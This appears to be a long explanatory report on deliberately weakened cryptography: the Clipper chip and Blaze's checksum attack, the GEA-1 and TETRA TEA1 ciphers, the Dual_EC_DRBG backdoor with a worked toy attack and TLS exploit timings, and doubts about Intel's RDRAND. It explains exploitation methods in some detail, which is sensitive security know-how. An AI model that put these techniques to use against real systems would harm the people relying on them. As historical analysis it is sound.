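A government can set the terms on which a company sells its products without owning the company. In the early 1990s American law classed encryption as a munition. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to export it, and officials made clear that they would not license what they could not break. With the Clipper chip, the American government tried to allow strong encryption while keeping access to it, and publicly announced that the chip would include a spare key for the police. In Europe, a standards body met export rules with radio ciphers that were much weaker than they looked, and users did not learn this for more than twenty years.

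### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. The cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and AT&T recalled the DES model and replaced it with one built around the chip. In return the government agreed to buy many of the replacements, which sold for over $1,000 each. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 and promised that manufacturers could freely export products containing it.

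The chip encrypted with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The two phones used a new session key for each call. Each chip also had a permanent "unit key", which two federal agencies held in escrow, half each. One of them was NIST, which also managed the programme, according to Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. Before any encrypted speech, the phone sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field" made up of

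32 bits (the chip's serial number) + 80 bits (the session key, encrypted with the unit key) + 16 bits (a checksum).

The chip encrypted this whole field with a "family key" that was the same in every chip.

To listen in, the police would record the call together with its access field, then decrypt the field with the family key to get the chip's serial number. They would take the serial number and their legal authorization to the two escrow agencies, each of which would release its half of the unit key. The combined key would decrypt the session key, which would decrypt the conversation. Anyone without the escrowed keys would have to break the Skipjack cipher.

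### Blaze's attack on the checksum

Escrow worked only if users sent genuine access fields, so a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field that passed its check. Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, set out to test that check. The NSA gave him prototypes of Tessera, a plug-in computer card whose chip used the same escrow system, and agreed to let him publish his results.

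The receiving chip had the session key but not the sender's unit key, which only the escrow agencies were supposed to hold. It therefore could not check whether the serial number was real or whether the 80 encrypted bits contained the right key. It could verify only the checksum, which depended on the session key, the starting value of the encryption and the rest of the field. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reports tests in which the card rejected both a field from an earlier session and a field with a single bit changed.

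Encryption with the family key mixed all 128 bits of a genuine field together, so a cheat could not edit one, but they could make one up at random. When a chip decrypted the invented field, its checksum would be an arbitrary 16-bit number with a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. The cheat's own card would test any field it was given, so they could try random fields in private until one passed, then send that one. The recipient's unmodified chip would accept the field and decrypt the message as usual. A wiretapper with the family key would find a valid checksum beside a meaningless serial number and 80 random bits. The escrow agencies would have no unit key to look up, and the field would contain no session key.

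Each guess took 38 milliseconds on the prototype, so the average search lasted

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes.

The search is too slow for setting up a phone call but fast enough for email, faxes and stored files, and Blaze built a working file-encryption program that used it. Sixty cards searching together would need less than 45 seconds. If both parties wanted to cheat, they did not need to search. The receiver's card could generate an access field and load it back into itself, and the sender would never transmit one.

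A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search on one card to about five years. But the 128-bit field had no room for it, and a longer field would probably have meant re-engineering many existing chips and products. To make room, Blaze suggested including only 64 bits of the session key and letting the police guess the other 16. Chips could also have been made to stop working after too many bad fields, but then anyone who could inject noise into a line could disable an honest user's phone.

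### Why the government dropped escrow

AT&T replied, in an article archived by the digital-rights group EFF, that Blaze had broken a card for stored data and email, whereas Clipper phones worked in real time and their users could not get at the access field. NIST (1994) went further and declared that the government had met its basic design objective. It argued that most Americans had minimal protection on their phones and faxes, and that voluntary escrow offered them strong security without ending lawful wiretaps, which no other available technology could do. AT&T's defence was fair for phone calls, where Blaze himself thought the search impractical, but it was a poor defence of the Tessera card, which was meant for uses where a delay of 42 minutes might not matter.

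Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* describes other attacks on Clipper and several rival escrow designs. Schneier's textbook describes how Alice could call Carol but send her an access field made by Bob's phone, so that the police would trace the conversation to Bob. A defendant could claim in court that this had happened, even if nobody had ever done it.

Blaze believes escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum. The growing database of unit keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. Clipper also required special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free, and criminals had little reason to buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap. AT&T remained the only company to make a full product with the chip. Officials tried several successor schemes under the name "key recovery", but by the end of the decade they had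 given up and relaxed the export rules.

Law enforcement had warned that strong encryption without escrow would shield criminals, spies and terrorists. Blaze responds with the official wiretap statistics for 2010, when investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often take the unencrypted text or the keys from a computer at one end of the conversation. These figures are too old to settle the argument about today's messaging apps. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia was still citing the Clipper chip as a warning against building government access into hardware.

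The government had announced Clipper's purpose, so critics could object before many people bought the device, and Blaze, using hardware from the NSA, found the checksum problem within about a year.

### GEA-1 in mobile data

Nobody gave users of GEA-1 any such notice. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed this secret cipher in the 1990s for GPRS, an early system for mobile internet access. It has a 64-bit key and three shift registers, the same basic part that the NSA used in its electronic designs for Crypto AG. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, published the first public attack. An attacker who knows 65 bits of the key stream, for instance because part of a message is predictable, can recover the cipher's starting state in about 2⁴⁰ steps with 44.5 GiB of memory. Compared with trying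 every key, this cuts the work by a factor of

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2²⁴ ≈ 17 million.

Lotus Notes also reduced the number of key bits to guess from 64 to 40, but only for the NSA, whereas anyone who worked out the weakness in GEA-1 could use it.

The flaw comes from an unusual interaction between the registers and the procedure that loads the key into them. To test whether it could be an accident, the team looked for other instances as weak as this one. XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored* reports that in a million tries they "never even got close". That is strong evidence of intent, though it is mathematical evidence rather than testimony from the designers. ETSI admitted to the news site Motherboard that the cipher contained a weakness.

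The weakness mattered because most websites at the time did not encrypt their own traffic, so GEA-1 was often the only protection. Most handsets still supported GEA-1 in 2021, according to the notes to *gea implementation* (2021), a software version of the cipher. Beierle and colleagues also broke its successor, GEA-2, with more effort, but found no sign that anyone had deliberately weakened it. CASA, the researchers' institute, reports in *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* that ETSI decided phones should stop supporting GEA-2 too.

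### TEA1 in police and industrial radios

TETRA, which ETSI standardized in 1995, is the most widely used police radio system outside the United States. Armies, railways, pipeline operators and power companies also use it. It has four original ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, all with 80-bit keys, and ETSI showed them only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. European emergency services and armed forces could use TEA2, and emergency services in friendly countries elsewhere could get TEA3. Police and soldiers in countries such as Iran could get only TEA1, but American pipelines and electricity grids used it as well, according to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*.

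Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, began work on the ciphers in 2021. Their paper *All cops are broadcasting* (2023) describes how they extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. The firmware stored the ciphers encrypted, and the radio ran them inside a protected area of its processor. A bug in the radio's command interface let the researchers run their own code on the chip outside that area. This code could clear selected parts of the protected memory from the processor's fast cache. Decryption then ran slightly slower whenever it needed a cleared part, and by averaging the delays over thousands of runs, the researchers worked out the key that protected the ciphers.

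Once they could read TEA1, the weakness was obvious. Before encrypting anything, the cipher compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits, and after that the key stream depends only on those 32 bits and on public frame numbers. The number of keys to try falls by a factor of

2⁸⁰ ÷ 2³² = 2⁴⁸ ≈ 280 trillion.

A single consumer graphics card tried all the possibilities in about 52 seconds. At that speed, a full 80-bit search would take some 460 million years. The attacker can recognize the right key because TETRA transmits certain messages several times, each with a different key stream, and only the correct key turns all the copies into the same text. The attacker transmits nothing and leaves no trace, and the attack also works on old recordings.

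Midnight Blue reported the weakness to the Dutch cyber security centre in December 2021 and made it public in July 2023. In the meantime, it learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it.

### ETSI's answer

ETSI disputed the word "backdoor". In a statement quoted in Schneier's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, it said that the findings "do not relate to any backdoors" and that it had specified the security standards together with national security agencies. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that TEA1 had to meet export controls and that "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable". He said that a committee of cryptographers,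 some of them members of government, had produced the ciphers, and that the TETRA project learned of the shorter key only on delivery. According to Crypto Museum, Philips Crypto in the Netherlands developed TEA1 between January 1996 and February 1997, and the weakening was part of the specification.

Asked why nobody had told the users, Murgatroyd replied that the algorithms were private. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the manufacturers knew and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd also assumed that 32 bits had been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to believe, because at the rate at which researchers broke 40-bit web encryption in 1996, a 32-bit key would have lasted about seven minutes. Midnight Blue showed this in practice by running its attack on a 1998 laptop, according to its page *TETRA:BURST*.

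Export rules explain why TEA1 was weak but not why it was disguised. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that a cipher with an openly 32-bit key would have satisfied the same rules. The paper calls the label "backdoor" debatable, partly because the weakness is plain to anyone who has the cipher's description. Users did not have that description, and ETSI has confirmed that the key reduction was deliberate and not public, so this report counts TEA1 as a documented backdoor. It is still unclear which governments helped set the limit, and Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone exploited the weakness.

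It is less clear whether TEA3 contains a backdoor. One of its substitution tables gives the same output for two different inputs, which is very unusual in a cipher. A cryptographer whom Zetter does not name said it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor", but Meijer and colleagues noticed that changing a single bit would make the table look much more like those in TEA1 and TEA2, which suggests a mistake. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers about the table, and they told him it was harmless. They were not a neutral source, but Gregor Leander, a Bochum cryptographer who worked on the GEA-1 attack, also examined the table and found no way to exploit it.

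### The findings of 2025

Repairing TEA1 would make it incompatible with existing radios, so the usual advice was to add a second layer, end-to-end encryption between the two radios. In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported on one such product, made by the radio manufacturer Sepura. According to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025), one of its encryption options uses AES, a respected public cipher, with a 128-bit key that the software deliberately cuts to 56 bits, the length of a DES key. That reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of 2⁷², about 5 × 10²¹. Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* repeats *WIRED*'s finding that it was unclear who was using the weakened version.

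Some operators had tried to escape TEA1 by running it alongside a stronger cipher while they replaced their radios. This exposed the stronger cipher too, because the network uses the same key for both. An eavesdropper can recover the key from TEA1 traffic and use it to read TEA2 or TEA3 traffic. The risk ends only when the operator has switched TEA1 off completely and then changed every network key. The researchers also showed that ETSI's fix for a separate flaw from 2023, which let attackers recover key streams whichever cipher a network used, did not work.

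According to *Police and military radios found using easily cracked encryption keys*, ETSI replied that end-to-end encryption was not part of its standard and that the choice lay with suppliers and their customers. The Critical Communications Alliance, an industry association, writes the end-to-end encryption specifications but normally releases them only under strict confidentiality agreements. Midnight Blue advises customers to find out whether their radios use the 56-bit version.

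## The Dual_EC_DRBG random-number standard, 2004–2014

TEA1's weakness stayed hidden because outsiders had no description of the cipher. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) appears to contain a backdoor even though NIST published its full description in June 2006 for anyone to download. Dual EC does its calculations on an elliptic curve with two fixed points, P and Q. The NSA supplied these points, which are the constants linked by the secret number.

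### The generator and its secret number

An elliptic curve in cryptography is a set of points (x, y) whose coordinates are whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so only remainders count. A straight line through two points meets the curve at a third point, and flipping the sign of that third point's y-coordinate gives the sum of the first two. Adding s copies of a point Q gives another point, written sQ. A computer can calculate sQ quickly even if s is 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ on a well-chosen curve. Finding s is called the elliptic-curve discrete-logarithm problem.

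Dual EC normally uses a NIST curve called P-256. Its internal state is a secret 256-bit number s. If x(…) stands for the x-coordinate of a point, each step of the generator consists of two calculations:

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP).

Someone who sees the output can nearly reconstruct the point sQ, but they cannot work out s from it. They also cannot get from sQ to sP unless they know how P and Q are related. Suppose, though, that they know a number d for which P = dQ. Then they can multiply the point they have reconstructed by d:

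d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, from which the attacker can compute every later output as the user's machine does, without learning s.

The 16 discarded bits hardly slow the attack. They have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, but about half of the resulting numbers are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve, which leaves about 2¹⁵ = 32,768 candidates. For each candidate, the attacker calculates what the generator would produce next and compares it with the actual output.

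The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is small enough to work through the attack by hand. Let Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6), and let the secret state be s = 2. The user's generator calculates 2Q = (6, 3) and outputs 6. It then calculates 2P = (16, 13), so its next state is 16.

The attacker sees only the 6. Putting x = 6 into the equation gives 216 + 12 + 2 = 230, which leaves 9 after division by 17. The square roots of 9 are 3 and 14, so the point was either (6, 3) or (6, 14). Multiplying by d gives

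3 × (6, 3) = (16, 13) and 3 × (6, 14) = (16, 4).

Both points have the x-coordinate 16, which is the secret state. The attacker calculates 16Q = (10, 11) and correctly predicts that the next output will be 10.

This toy version discards no bits and mixes in no fresh input as it runs. Its curve is so small that anyone could find d by trying every multiple of Q, whereas P-256 has about 2²⁵⁶ points. In the published standard, P was the curve's usual starting point, so a saboteur would have had to rig Q instead, by choosing d and calculating Q = (1/d)P. In the toy version, 1/d is 13, because the curve has 19 points (counting a "zero" point) and 3 × 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. Multiplying (10, 6) by 13 gives (5, 1).

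### Through three standards bodies

Dual EC reached NIST through two less open standards organizations, the international body ISO and the American non-profit ANSI. By the summer of 2003, ISO had a draft on random number generation that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and submitted a 153-page replacement based on unfinished work at ANSI. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the replacement already contained Dual EC with the same points P and Q that NIST later published. In 2005, ISO issued a standard that included the generator.

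Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, describe the decision to take the generator through ANSI and ISO before NIST as clever. Academic cryptographers examine most proposals at NIST, but few universities can afford ANSI membership, and ISO admits only national standards bodies. By the time the generator came before NIST, it looked as if others had already reviewed it.

NSA staff took part in NIST's workshop on random numbers in July 2004, but Don Johnson of Entrust presented Dual EC. By various estimates, it was hundreds to thousands of times slower than the three other generators that NIST adopted. In his slides, Johnson justified this by claiming "increased assurance", because the generator's security rested on a recognized hard mathematical problem. Users did not know where the point Q came from, however, which undermined this argument.

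A standard way to choose such a point openly is to put a published phrase through a hash, a function that scrambles its input into a number of fixed length, and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the designer would have to solve the discrete-logarithm problem to find d. On 27 October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST, who co-wrote the standard, asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Anyone with that private key would have d. He wrote that Q could have come from an open procedure instead, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not free to discuss it in public.

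Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had missed the significance of this. His notes on an internal draft show how much he relied on others for the mathematics. He wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside a passage on the security of Dual EC and asked for someone who understood the attacks to check it.

### Warnings before publication

At least two groups outside the NSA understood the backdoor before NIST published the standard. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company specializing in elliptic-curve cryptography, described it in a provisional patent application in January 2005. They wanted to patent both keeping d as a form of key escrow and choosing the points so that nobody could know d. They also noted that web encryption begins with an exchange of unencrypted random values, which would give the holder of d the output needed to use the backdoor.

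The US patent office sent Certicom's patent application to the Defense Department in the spring of 2005 to decide whether it should be secret. The department recommended against secrecy in February 2006, and the full text appeared online that July, a month after the standard was published. Hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013. Brown later explained that he had tried to make the possibility of a backdoor public, "at first quietly", and had expected the publicity in 2007 to make NIST withdraw the points. Certicom apparently never warned ANSI's committee, although it was developing a patent on the problem.

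Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, raised the attack with ANSI in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification, and it said that other users could reasonably generate their own. The weakness therefore survived even though the agency had known of the objection for at least a year before publication.

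NIST responded with an appendix on how to generate new points, but it advised against doing so. This option was useless to many companies because another paragraph required products seeking certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's requirements for encryption equipment, to use the points in the standard.

In 2006 NIST had another chance to close the backdoor without deciding whether it existed. In March the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that some sequences of output bits were slightly more likely than others, a bias larger than the designers had acknowledged. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in Eindhoven improved his attack in May. The obvious repair, discarding far more bits at each step, would also have closed the backdoor. With 128 bits missing, the holder of d would have had up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try instead of 2¹⁶. NIST was still editing the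 text in May and had acted on other comments that arrived after its deadline, but it published Dual EC in June without reducing the bias.

### The change of March 2007

The 2006 text contained an obstacle to the backdoor. It let a program mix "additional input", such as the time, into the state whenever it asked for random numbers. The generator put this input through a hash H and combined the result with the state bit by bit, an operation written ⊕. One request then ran as follows:

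t = s ⊕ H(input)

s₁ = x(tP)

output = x(s₁Q).

The attacker can use the output to calculate s₁P, as before. But the next request begins with s₁ ⊕ H(new input), and the attacker does not know s₁. Knowing s₁P does not help them, even if they can guess the new input exactly. They can continue only if they see more than one 30-byte block from a single request.

In March 2007 NIST added a step at the end of each request:

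s₂ = x(s₁P).

The backdoor gives the attacker this number. The next request mixes the new input into s₂, so an attacker who can guess the input can predict the generator's output again.

The official purpose was "backtracking resistance". Under the 2006 text, someone who stole the current state could work out the random number that the generator had just produced. Bernstein and colleagues point out that absorbing the next input before updating the state would have given the same protection with less computation, and without helping the holder of d. The choice looks suspicious, but the record does not show why NIST made it. It did not affect any of the attacks that researchers later carried out on real software.

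### The talk by Shumow and Ferguson

Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow made the problem widely known in August 2007, in a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, object that the standard gives Q as a constant without stating how it was derived, and describe how someone who knows the number linking the two points can recover the generator's internal state. The speakers stressed that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor. They suggested varying the points and shortening the output.

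In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier (2007) advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. He could not see what the NSA stood to gain, because the trapdoor was public and rather obvious, and the generator was too slow for anyone to choose willingly. NIST wrote to him that November that it was not withdrawing the generator, because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers.

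No outsider could have supplied that evidence. Some number d links any two points P and Q, even an honestly chosen pair, because the number of points on P-256 is prime. A Q calculated from a secret d looks exactly like one picked at random. To show that somebody knows d, an outsider would have to find d by solving the discrete-logarithm problem.

Anyone who had d could prove it by publishing the number, since others could then check that dQ equals P, but someone without d has no comparable way to prove that they lack it. The NSA could have ruled out the suspicion only by generating Q openly at the start, a method that Johnson said the agency had blocked. NIST should have asked whether the NSA had been in a position to keep d, a question that Shumow and Ferguson had already answered.

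### RSA's default and the Snowden documents

Manufacturers had built Dual EC into many products besides Juniper's firewalls, although cryptographers who followed the debate assumed that nobody would use it after 2007. Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS*, part of a website by Bernstein, Lange and other researchers, counts hundreds of implementations that had passed government certification. Most importantly, Dual EC was the default generator in RSA's BSAFE, a collection of encryption software that other companies built into their own products. Programmers could therefore use Dual EC without choosing it.

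On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published stories about the NSA's campaign against encryption, based on Snowden's documents. The agency called the campaign Bullrun, and the researchers later named their website after it. The SIGINT Enabling Project was the part of the campaign that worked on commercial products and standards. Its targets included web encryption, VPNs and encrypted chat.

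The Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. It also reported that the agency had written the standard, pushed it on the international group and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". Kostyuk and Landau note that the first article did not name Dual EC, although its description left little doubt, and that the Times identified it several days later. The leaked budget request names no products, so the link to Dual EC depends mostly on the newspaper's account of the memos.

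On 19 September the cryptographer Matthew Green updated his blog post *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) to report that RSA had warned developers not to use Dual EC, the default generator in its BSAFE library. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default. According to Reuters, RSA's business managers had made the decision, not its technical staff.

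RSA denies having known of a backdoor. Its executive chairman, Art Coviello, said in the opening speech of the company's 2014 conference that RSA's customers for encryption tools were increasingly the federal government and companies selling to it, and that using the algorithm as a default "allowed us to meet government certification requirements". This would explain why RSA offered Dual EC, but not why RSA made it the default, since the standard's three other generators were also approved and were far faster. The contract remains an allegation by Reuters. If the report is right, the payment shows that the NSA wanted the generator in wide use, but RSA could have accepted the money without knowing why.

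### Attacks on web encryption

A backdoor in a generator does not by itself let an attacker read traffic. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tested what an attacker who knew d could do to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. They studied four software libraries: RSA's BSAFE for C, BSAFE for Java, Microsoft's SChannel, and OpenSSL. Because they did not know the d for the official points, they replaced P and Q in each library with points of their own. For the RSA and Microsoft products, they had to reverse-engineer the compiled code to find every constant that depended on the points.

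At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends 28 random bytes and usually a session identifier of up to 32 bytes, both unencrypted. An attacker who knows the backdoor can use these, like the nonces in a VPN, to recover secret values that come from the same generator. The amount of computation required depends on small details of the software.

| Library | Dual EC the default? | Longest search on the researchers' cluster | Main reason |
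|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | Yes | 2.4 seconds | The visible bytes always contain a complete output block |
| BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes | Only 28 of the 32 bytes of the x-coordinate are visible |
| SChannel, using earlier connections | No | 63 minutes | Only 28 bytes are visible |
| SChannel, using one connection | No | 183 minutes | The software alters part of the session identifier |
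| OpenSSL, repaired | No | From about 1 second to 83 minutes or more | The time depends on how much additional input the attacker must guess |

In the C version of BSAFE, the session identifier and the 28 random bytes together make 60 bytes from one continuous stream. Somewhere among them is a complete 30-byte block, and the attacker tries each of 30 possible starting positions:

30 × 2¹⁵ ≈ 1 million candidates.

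The attacker sees only 28 bytes from the Java version, so 32 bits are missing instead of 16, which leaves about 2³¹ (2.1 billion) candidates. Searching them all was still affordable. Most of the attacks used between a thousandth of a cent and one dollar of electricity, and Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 processors could finish nearly all of them within a minute.

The attacker can work from recorded traffic and usually needs only one direction of it. SChannel reuses its temporary key for two hours, so an attacker who recovers the key from one connection can decrypt every connection that relies on it during that period. If the server uses certain types of digital signature, the attacker can also calculate its permanent signing key and then impersonate the server.

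The tests also showed that a programming mistake can defeat a backdoor. OpenSSL's certified version of Dual EC did not run because of a bug that the testing laboratories had missed, and the researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack the generator. The bug suggests that few people, if any, had ever used Dual EC through OpenSSL, although a company might have fixed it privately.

The number of exposed connections is harder to estimate. The Java version of BSAFE marks its session identifiers with a recognizable piece of text, and an internet-wide scan found the mark on only 386 of 8 million public web servers. The scan does not cover the C version, or products that RSA's customers used inside their own networks.

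### Extended Random

Several proposed additions to TLS would have made the attacks cheaper. The best known is Extended Random, which Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA put forward in 2008 with Defense Department funding. It lets each side of a connection send a longer random value. The attacker then sees at least one complete block of output, and the search falls from about 2³¹ candidates to 2¹⁵, a factor of

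2³¹ ÷ 2¹⁵ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

This saves an hour when attacking a single connection, but could make the difference in whether attacking millions is feasible. Dual EC also has versions on larger curves, with output blocks of 368 and 504 bits. Ordinary TLS reveals too little of these blocks for the backdoor to work, but a long enough random value would reveal enough.

The proposal's stated reason was that public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level, so that the usual 224 bits were too few for 128-bit security. Bernstein and colleagues find no attack that this would prevent. The purpose of the value is to avoid repetition, and if a server produced 10¹⁸ of them, the chance that any two would match is about

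(10¹⁸)² ÷ (2 × 2²²⁴) ≈ 2 × 10⁻³².

Checkoway and colleagues found working code for Extended Random in BSAFE's Java library, but a single setting had switched it off, and they had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with it on. The news site Threatpost went further, presenting Extended Random as new evidence that the NSA had used a second tool in BSAFE to help its spying. In an earlier survey of TLS traffic, clients requested it in about one of every 77,000 connections, so somebody was using software that supported it. The standards body for internet protocols never adopted the proposal, and none of the times in the table depend on it.

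### The case for and against the NSA

NIST slides that Kelsey presented in December 2013 trace P and Q to the designers of Dual EC at the NSA, and correspondence from 2004 shows that the agency rejected an open way of choosing Q. The agency's programme for influencing standards is also documented. Checkoway and colleagues demonstrated the weakness by decrypting real TLS connections using points they had chosen themselves. It is an inference, however, that the NSA kept d and designed the generator in order to have it.

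Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, offered an innocent explanation in a May 2014 talk. He said the agency needed Dual EC in the standard because it wanted to use the generator in its own equipment. He had expected nobody else to adopt anything so ugly and slow, and said he had told the people writing the standard that others could use any parameters they liked. He also challenged critics to generate their own points and recover the generator's state in real life, and said no one had done so.

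Checkoway and colleagues had published such a test the month before. Products that needed certification could not use other points. If Reuters is right about the contract, the NSA also paid to have the generator supplied to the users George expected to avoid it. George's account does explain why the NSA asked for certification. But if the agency had wanted Dual EC only for its own use, it would not have needed to suppress discussion of an openly generated Q. It could have published one safe point for everyone else and kept its own as an option.

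Researchers still differ over how firmly to say that the NSA acted deliberately. Kostyuk and Landau write that the agency built a backdoor into the standard. Project Bullrun's *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem* leaves intent open and argues that defenders should care about what the designers were able to do. The second approach is more useful to a standards body, which has to judge a proposal before any internal documents leak. The evidence of intent is still strong, because the NSA had a programme for weakening standards, blocked the one procedure that would have cleared it of suspicion, and kept the original points after others had explained the danger.

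### NIST after the disclosures

NIST reopened the standard for comment on 10 September 2013, and that month it issued a bulletin strongly recommending against using Dual EC. It published a draft without Dual EC on 21 April 2014. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the final revision followed in June 2015.

Repairing NIST's reputation was harder, because its dependence on the NSA was an old problem. A 1987 law made NIST responsible for civilian cryptographic standards but required it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. A 1989 agreement between the two agencies allowed either to take disputes up to the secretaries of commerce and defense, an arrangement that favoured the Pentagon. In 1994 NIST approved the Clipper system as a federal standard, although 318 of the 320 public comments opposed it. NIST won over many cryptographers later in the decade by holding an open international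 competition for AES, the cipher that replaced DES, and choosing a design by two Belgians.

Kostyuk and Landau conclude that NIST failed with Dual EC because it did not expect the NSA to act as an adversary. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the generator and found none, but did not ask whether someone could have. It had only four cryptographers at the time. Outside experts who reviewed its procedures in 2014 wanted it to be able to assess and reject the NSA's advice. By 2019 NIST had more than tripled its number of cryptographers. It now accepts proposals for standards only in writing, and promises to name the NSA as the designer whenever the agency contributes an algorithm. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

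Academic cryptographers returned to working with NIST sooner than might have been expected. In 2015 NIST began work on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and leading cryptographers from around the world attended the first workshop. NIST later received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. Bernstein continued to suspect that NIST and the NSA had private channels, but Kostyuk and Landau describe him as largely an outlier. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who had served on the review panel, thought that NIST was doing its best in a difficult situation.

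Kostyuk and Landau attribute this partly to goodwill and partly to a lack of alternatives. The affair made some governments and companies more eager to develop their own standards, but almost a decade later Kostyuk and Landau could find no credible replacement for NIST. A European project in the early 2000s had produced good algorithms, but it was a research programme and was not intended to take over NIST's role. Some of their evidence comes from people with long ties to NIST, and Landau once sat on a board that advised it.

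Entering a NIST competition is also an uncertain sign of trust in the agency. Researchers can examine each other's entries in public, so they do not have to take NIST's word for the result, and they have a strong professional reason to enter. One senior cryptographer from Asia told Kostyuk and Landau that an algorithm NIST chooses is used all over the world.

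## Distrust of Intel's on-chip random number generator, 2011–2025

Cryptographers could find the weakness in Dual EC because NIST had published the formula. Outsiders can read a description of a random number generator built into a processor, but they cannot check that the chip follows it. Developers of free operating systems faced this problem when Intel added a generator to its Ivy Bridge processors, along with an instruction called RDRAND that lets any program fetch numbers from it. The generator complies with the same NIST publication that contained Dual EC, but it uses a different method, based on the cipher AES. No insider has reported a backdoor in it, and no document or test has provided evidence of one. The dispute was about how far to rely on the generator when only Intel could vouch for it.

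### From noise to numbers

The randomness comes from two inverters, small circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, connected in a loop. When the loop switches on, it hovers briefly between two stable states until electrical noise tips it one way, which yields one random bit. The circuit does this about three billion times a second. According to *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), a health test then checks the bits for signs that the noise has failed, a conditioner uses AES to condense the bits into seeds, and a "rate matcher" stretches each seed into a longer series of numbers.

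The rate matcher holds two secret 128-bit values, a key K and a counter c. For each random number r, it adds 1 to the counter and encrypts the result:

r = AES_K(c + 1).

The generator then encrypts the next two counter values and uses the results to change K and c. It mixes in a new seed whenever the conditioner has one ready, at least once every 512 numbers. Software receives only r. Intel left out the usual test connections because an attacker might use them to tamper with the generator, so users cannot see the raw noise, K or c. The generator tests itself each time the chip powers up.

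Intel wanted programmers to rely on its generator. David Johnston, who designed it, advised them in 2012 to "eliminate software PRNGs", the generators that run in programs and operating systems, and to use RDRAND whenever they needed a random number.

### Why testing the output proves little

Ted Ts'o wrote the Linux kernel's original random number generator (the kernel is the core of the operating system). Ts'o (2011), in *random*, pointed out that if Intel and the NSA colluded competently, nobody would ever know. The chip could hold a counter that begins at a random value and encrypt it with a key k that only the NSA knows. If the cipher were AES, the numbers would be

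r₁ = AES_k(c + 1), r₂ = AES_k(c + 2), and so on.

An eavesdropper who knows k needs to see only one of these numbers, such as a nonce, to decrypt it, recover the counter and compute all the numbers that follow. Everyone else sees counter values encrypted with AES under an unknown key, which is also what an honest generator produces. To tell the two apart in practice, a tester would have to find a pattern in AES output, which would amount to breaking the cipher. Ts'o thought the scheme could be exposed only if someone involved leaked the algorithm and the key.

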